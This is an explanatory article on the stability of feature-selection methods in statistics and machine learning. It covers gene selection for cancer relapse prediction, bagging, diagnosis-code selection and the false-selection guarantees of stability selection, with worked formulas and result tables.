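The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who relapsed than to one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for lists of 100 genes with a simple classifier that assigns each patient to the group whose average profile is more similar to the patient's. For the last column, they selected genes in one dataset, then trained and tested the classifier in the others.

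| Selection method | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| *t*-test | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Random genes | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Relative entropy | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The standard errors are around 0.15, so the figures don't establish that either method is worse than random selection. In the same-dataset comparison, no method was significantly better than random selection, although the *t*-test was significantly better than relative entropy. Random genes do well because so many genes are related to survival that a random list of 100 is likely to include some of them. The gap between random and deliberate selection was larger for shorter lists.

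The stronger evidence is Haury and colleagues' finding that the two methods kept choosing genes with low activity and a few extreme values, almost regardless of which patients had relapsed. If one group of patients happens to have more of a gene's extreme values, the gene's variance differs greatly between the groups, and both methods count this as an important difference.

For normally distributed values, the Bhattacharyya distance is

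(μ₁ − μ₂)² / [4(σ₁² + σ₂²)] + ½ ln[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages in the two groups, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose each group has 50 patients. A useful gene differs between the groups by half a standard deviation on average and has the same variance in both. Its distance is 0.03. A useless gene has the same distribution in both groups, except that one patient has a value 12 standard deviations above the average. That one value nearly quadruples the variance in the patient's group, and the distance is 0.11, so the useless gene ranks higher. The *t*-test divides the difference in averages by its standard error, which gives about 2.5 for the useful gene and 0.8 for the useless one.

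Such outliers tend to recur in the same genes, so the two methods still favor those genes when the patients change. They remained more stable than random selection when Haury and colleagues compared separate studies. The methods' gene lists also looked meaningful, because simple ranking methods like these tended to select more genes that share known biological functions. The researchers warn that the lists would probably lead to wrong interpretations, and suggest first removing genes that vary little.

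An analyst can check for such a preference by shuffling the answers separately in each refit and recalculating the stability score. The shuffled answers contain no information about the features, so any agreement beyond chance must come from the features themselves. For example, the rule that selects the first ten columns would still score 1.

### Stability that averaging guarantees

Researchers can also make a method more stable without making it better. One way is bagging, which runs a method on many resampled training sets and averages the outputs. In the breast cancer study, merging the rankings from 50 bootstrap samples significantly improved the stability of only two methods, relative entropy and Bhattacharyya distance. It did not significantly improve any method's accuracy.

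Barber and Samworth prove that averaging guarantees a form of stability for any method whose output is a number between 0 and 1. They measure stability by the average squared change in the output when the data change slightly, such as when a randomly chosen example is deleted. Their limit on this average depends on how the data are resampled and altered, but not on the method.

A selection frequency is an average of this kind, because each run outputs 1 if it selects the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If the frequency is computed over every possible half-size subsample of *n* examples, deleting one example at random changes it by a mean squared amount of at most 1/(4(*n* − 1)). With 101 examples, the root-mean-square change is therefore at most 0.05. An output between 0 and 1 has limited variation, and dividing it among 101 examples leaves most of them with little influence.

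The guarantee applies even to a method that picks 10 of 100 features at random. After enough runs, every feature has a selection frequency of about 0.1. These frequencies are stable but contain no information about which features matter.

The guarantee also covers only the averages. If an analyst keeps only the ten features with the highest frequencies, a tiny change can replace one feature with another. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, make the same distinction for classifiers, whose predicted probabilities can be stable while the predicted class is not.

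Subbagging averages over subsamples instead of bootstrap samples. In a test on models that assign causes of death from interviews with relatives, it could make unstable classifiers much more stable, but it made some stable ones less so. One reason is that analysts can average over only a limited number of subsamples. A frequency of 0.5 estimated from 100 subsamples has a standard error of 0.05, and halving that error takes 400 subsamples.

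Averaging can raise or lower accuracy. Edelhertz and colleagues discuss Grandvalet's argument that bagging evens out the influence of the training examples. This helps if the most influential examples are errors or freak cases, but does harm if they are unusually informative.

### Did the most stable selector predict best?

*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* reports both stability and accuracy for methods that select diagnosis codes to predict opioid use disorder, so the two can be compared directly. Its main accuracy measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is the share of flagged patients who have the disorder, averaged over all possible cutoffs for flagging. Flagging patients at random would give an AUPRC of about 0.012, because 1.16% of patients had the disorder.

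The study trained several prediction models on the selected codes. The main one was a transformer, a neural network that here reads each patient's codes in chronological order. The table also shows logistic regression, a much simpler model.

| Selection method | Jaccard, top 100 codes | AUPRC of transformer, top 500 | AUPRC of logistic regression, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.983 | 0.291 | 0.047 |
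| Recurrence enrichment | 0.950 | 0.191 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees with SHAP | 0.765 | 0.266 | 0.047 |
| Elastic net | 0.689 | 0.216 | 0.066 |

With the transformer, the most stable of the four methods predicted best, but the second most stable predicted worst, well behind the much less stable elastic net. With logistic regression, the least stable method predicted best. The number of codes mattered more than the method, since a transformer that used all 1,908 codes had an AUPRC of 0.458.

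At 300 codes, ranking the four methods by stability gave the same order as ranking them by the transformer's AUPRC, except that two neighbouring methods were swapped. This is weak support for the argument, because one in six random orderings of four methods would match at least as well.

The formula for gradient sensitivity suggests why it was so stable. The method starts by giving everyone the same predicted risk, *r*, which is the overall share of patients with the disorder. For each hospital encounter, it multiplies the size of the prediction error by the logarithm of 1 plus the number of times the patient has had the code, then adds up the results. The error is 1 − *r* for someone with the disorder and *r* for someone without it. People without the disorder have small errors but are far more numerous, and the two effects cancel out. If encounters contain the same share of cases as the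 patient population, a code's score is proportional to

average log count with the disorder + average log count without it

A common code can therefore get a high score even if it is equally common in both groups. If its average is 0.30 in each group, its score is the sum, 0.60. A code with an average of 0.20 among people with the disorder and 0.02 among the rest scores only 0.22, although it is far more informative. Resampling millions of patients hardly changes how common each code is, so it hardly changes the ranking either.

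Recurrence enrichment subtracts one group's average count from the other's, so a code ranks highly only if it is more common among people with the disorder. Its rankings were also stable, but its codes were less useful to the transformer. Common codes may have helped because they gave the transformer some information about nearly every patient. Whatever the reason, good predictions from the most stable list don't show that each code on it is linked to opioid use disorder.

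### Where stability improved the selection

In other experiments, more stable methods were also better. The *t*-test had both the highest average accuracy and the best overall stability in the breast cancer study. A real difference in average activity helps prediction and tends to reappear in new patients.

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether stability could help choose the lasso's penalty. They simulated data with 100 features, 50 of them relevant, and varied the correlation between the relevant features. They used 1,000 examples to choose the penalty and another 1,000 to select the final features. In one version, they chose the penalty that gave the best fit to examples left out of the bootstrap samples. In the other, they accepted a slightly worse fit in exchange for higher stability.

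| Correlation between relevant features | Best fit: irrelevant features selected | Best fit: relevant features missed | Fit and stability: irrelevant features selected | Fit and stability: relevant features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 38 | 0 | 39 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the best-fitting model used 12 relevant and 12 irrelevant features. Taking stability into account removed all the irrelevant features and one relevant one. That is an improvement for someone who plans to study every feature on the list. But the more stable model still missed 39 of the 50 relevant features, so a feature it left out may still matter.

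In the elastic net experiment described earlier, a stronger penalty likewise improved the selection and raised stability from 0.34 to 0.98. The error stayed at 14%, so an analyst who looked only at the error would have had no reason to prefer the stronger penalty.

These simulations compare different penalties for the same method, and their irrelevant features are unrelated to the answer and to the relevant features. An irrelevant feature can enter the model only through accidental patterns, which differ between samples, so in these simulations unstable selection is a good sign that a feature is irrelevant. The researchers also always weighed stability against fit, which rules out a model that is stable only because it ignores the data. Each row of the table reports one final selection, so the exact counts would vary if the simulations were repeated.

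### How stability selection limits false selections

Stability selection derives a mathematical guarantee from the idea that accidental patterns rarely repeat. It draws many half-size subsamples of the data and keeps the features selected in at least a fraction π of them. In a simple version, the analyst lowers the lasso's penalty on each subsample until a fixed number of features, *q*, have entered the model.

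Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, under two assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant features kept is at most

*q*² / [(2π − 1)*d*]

where *d* is the number of candidate features and π is above 0.5. If the analyst uses a range of penalties, *q* is the average number of different features selected across the whole range. A feature is irrelevant if its true weight is zero, so a feature that only stands in for a relevant one counts as a false selection.

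One assumption is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their chances of selection. The other is that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, so it selects relevant features at least as often as irrelevant ones. Together, these assumptions imply that the lasso selects each irrelevant feature in a subsample with probability at most *q*/*d*.

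The rest of the proof uses splits of the data into two disjoint halves. The halves are independent, so the method selects a given irrelevant feature in both with probability at most (*q*/*d*)². A feature selected in 90% of all halves is missing from 10% of them, so it must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. In general, a feature selected in at least a share π of all halves is selected in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. For an irrelevant feature, the average of this second share is at most (*q*/*d*)², so it reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most (*q*/*d*)²/(2π − 1). Summing this probability over at most *d* irrelevant features gives the bound.

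With 1,000 candidates, 20 features per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. The procedure would therefore keep at most 0.5 irrelevant features on average over many repeats of the whole study. The table shows how the bound changes with the settings. Its last column follows from the selection frequencies adding up to *q*, which means at most *q*/π features can reach the cutoff.

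| Candidates | Selected per run | Cutoff | Bound on expected false selections | Most features that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 |

When each run selects five of ten features, the bound allows three false selections in a list of at most five, which is almost no protection. An irrelevant feature may have a 50% chance of being selected in one half of the data and a 25% chance in both, so selection in both halves is weak evidence that a feature is relevant. If each run selects 20 of 1,000 features, those chances are 2% and 0.04%. Selecting only two of the ten features per run lowers the bound to 0.5, but then the procedure can't keep more than two features, however many are relevant.

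*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends making *q*, the number of features selected in each subsample, large enough to include every relevant feature. If 20 of 100 candidate features are relevant, *q* must be at least 20, and the bound on the expected number of false selections is then at least 5 at a cutoff of 0.9.

Some software selects far more features per run. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) presents a tool that selects every feature with above-median importance, or about half of them, and uses a default cutoff of 0.7. If the theorem applied, its bound would be 0.625*d*, or 62.5 false selections among 100 candidates. The actual number would usually be lower but could still be substantial. Suppose all 100 candidates are noise and a method selects the 50 with the strongest correlations in each half-size subsample. About 15 of the 100 would reach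 a frequency of 0.7, because accidental patterns in the full dataset recur in its subsamples, and drawing more subsamples wouldn't remove them.

### When irrelevant features are not alike

The exchangeability assumption excludes the counterexamples described above. A rule that always selects the first ten columns gives some irrelevant features a selection probability of 1 and the others 0. Relative entropy favours irrelevant genes with outliers over those without. In both cases, irrelevant features have unequal chances of selection, so the bound doesn't apply. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that the assumption is "perhaps stronger than one would wish".

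Shah and Samworth's version uses disjoint pairs of subsamples, and the bound they prove for it holds even with a single pair. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that this bound needs neither exchangeability nor the assumption about random guessing. But it limits a different quantity, the expected number of features kept despite a low selection probability. A useless column that the method always selects has a high selection probability, so it doesn't count as an error. Without an assumption that links selection to relevance, the bound concerns only how consistently the method selects features.

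Correlated features can break exchangeability even with an ordinary lasso. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) show in *2D Stability Selection* that stability selection can consistently choose irrelevant features that are correlated with several relevant ones. Suppose the relevant features are uncorrelated with one another and have positive weights. The lasso can keep selecting an irrelevant feature, however large the sample, if its correlations with the relevant features add up to more than 1. Such a feature resembles a blend of the relevant ones, so one weight on it can replace parts of several other weights and lower the total penalty.

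In a simulation with 100 examples and 1,000 features, five features were relevant, one strongly and four weakly. These five were uncorrelated with one another, but ten irrelevant features were correlated with them. Those ten were selected 47% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the four weakly relevant features. A selection-frequency cutoff of 90% would probably exclude nearly all of both groups, while a cutoff low enough to keep most of the weakly relevant features would also include some of the irrelevant ones.

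Resampling can't solve this, because it changes which examples the lasso is fitted to but not how the features are related. Nouraie and colleagues also add random noise to the feature values. At a moderate noise level, the average selection frequency of the ten irrelevant features fell to 9%. With weaker noise, the weak relevant features were still selected 54% to 62% of the time. On average, the noise works like a ridge penalty, and an ordinary elastic net also excluded the irrelevant features. Nouraie and colleagues show that the noise can make selection worse in other datasets.

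Stability selection doesn't guarantee a more stable list. It was more stable than the lasso in the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, but in the breast cancer study, ranking genes by how often the lasso selected them was not significantly more stable than running the lasso once. That study kept the 100 most frequently selected genes instead of applying a cutoff, so the bound on false selections didn't apply either.

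### Claims that higher stability can support

Higher stability on disjoint training sets is good evidence that another research group will get a similar list of genes if it uses the same method on similar data. This holds even for the methods that favour genes with outliers, although the genes they consistently select may not matter.

A claim that the selected features are relevant needs more support. The selection must depend on the answers, each run must select only a small share of the candidates, and no irrelevant feature can have a lasting advantage over the others, such as outliers or a correlation with a relevant feature. If these conditions hold, a feature with a very high selection frequency is probably relevant. A low frequency is much weaker evidence of irrelevance, because the lasso may alternate between features that are nearly copies of each other.

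Stability is also a reasonable way to choose between two settings of one method that predict equally well, as in the elastic net experiment. It is a less reliable way to choose between different methods, because each may have its own fixed biases. An analyst can test directly on new cases whether one method predicts better than another. Stability is a poor substitute for that test, and *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* found no general link between stability and predictive accuracy.

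*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) combines stability with other evidence to find properties of DNA sequences that predict a biological outcome. The software checks whether each property is selected consistently in random subsamples, is related to the outcome by itself, and makes the model less accurate when removed. It groups properties that express the same idea before reporting results.

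In one test, the researchers looked for what distinguishes the places in mouse DNA where a gene-silencing mark returns first after a drug has removed it. The density of CpG, a C followed by a G, passed all three checks and by itself had an AUC of 0.84 on new sequences. Earlier laboratory work had shown that inserting DNA rich in G and C is enough to start the mark. That experiment is evidence of a cause, which agreement between refits cannot provide.
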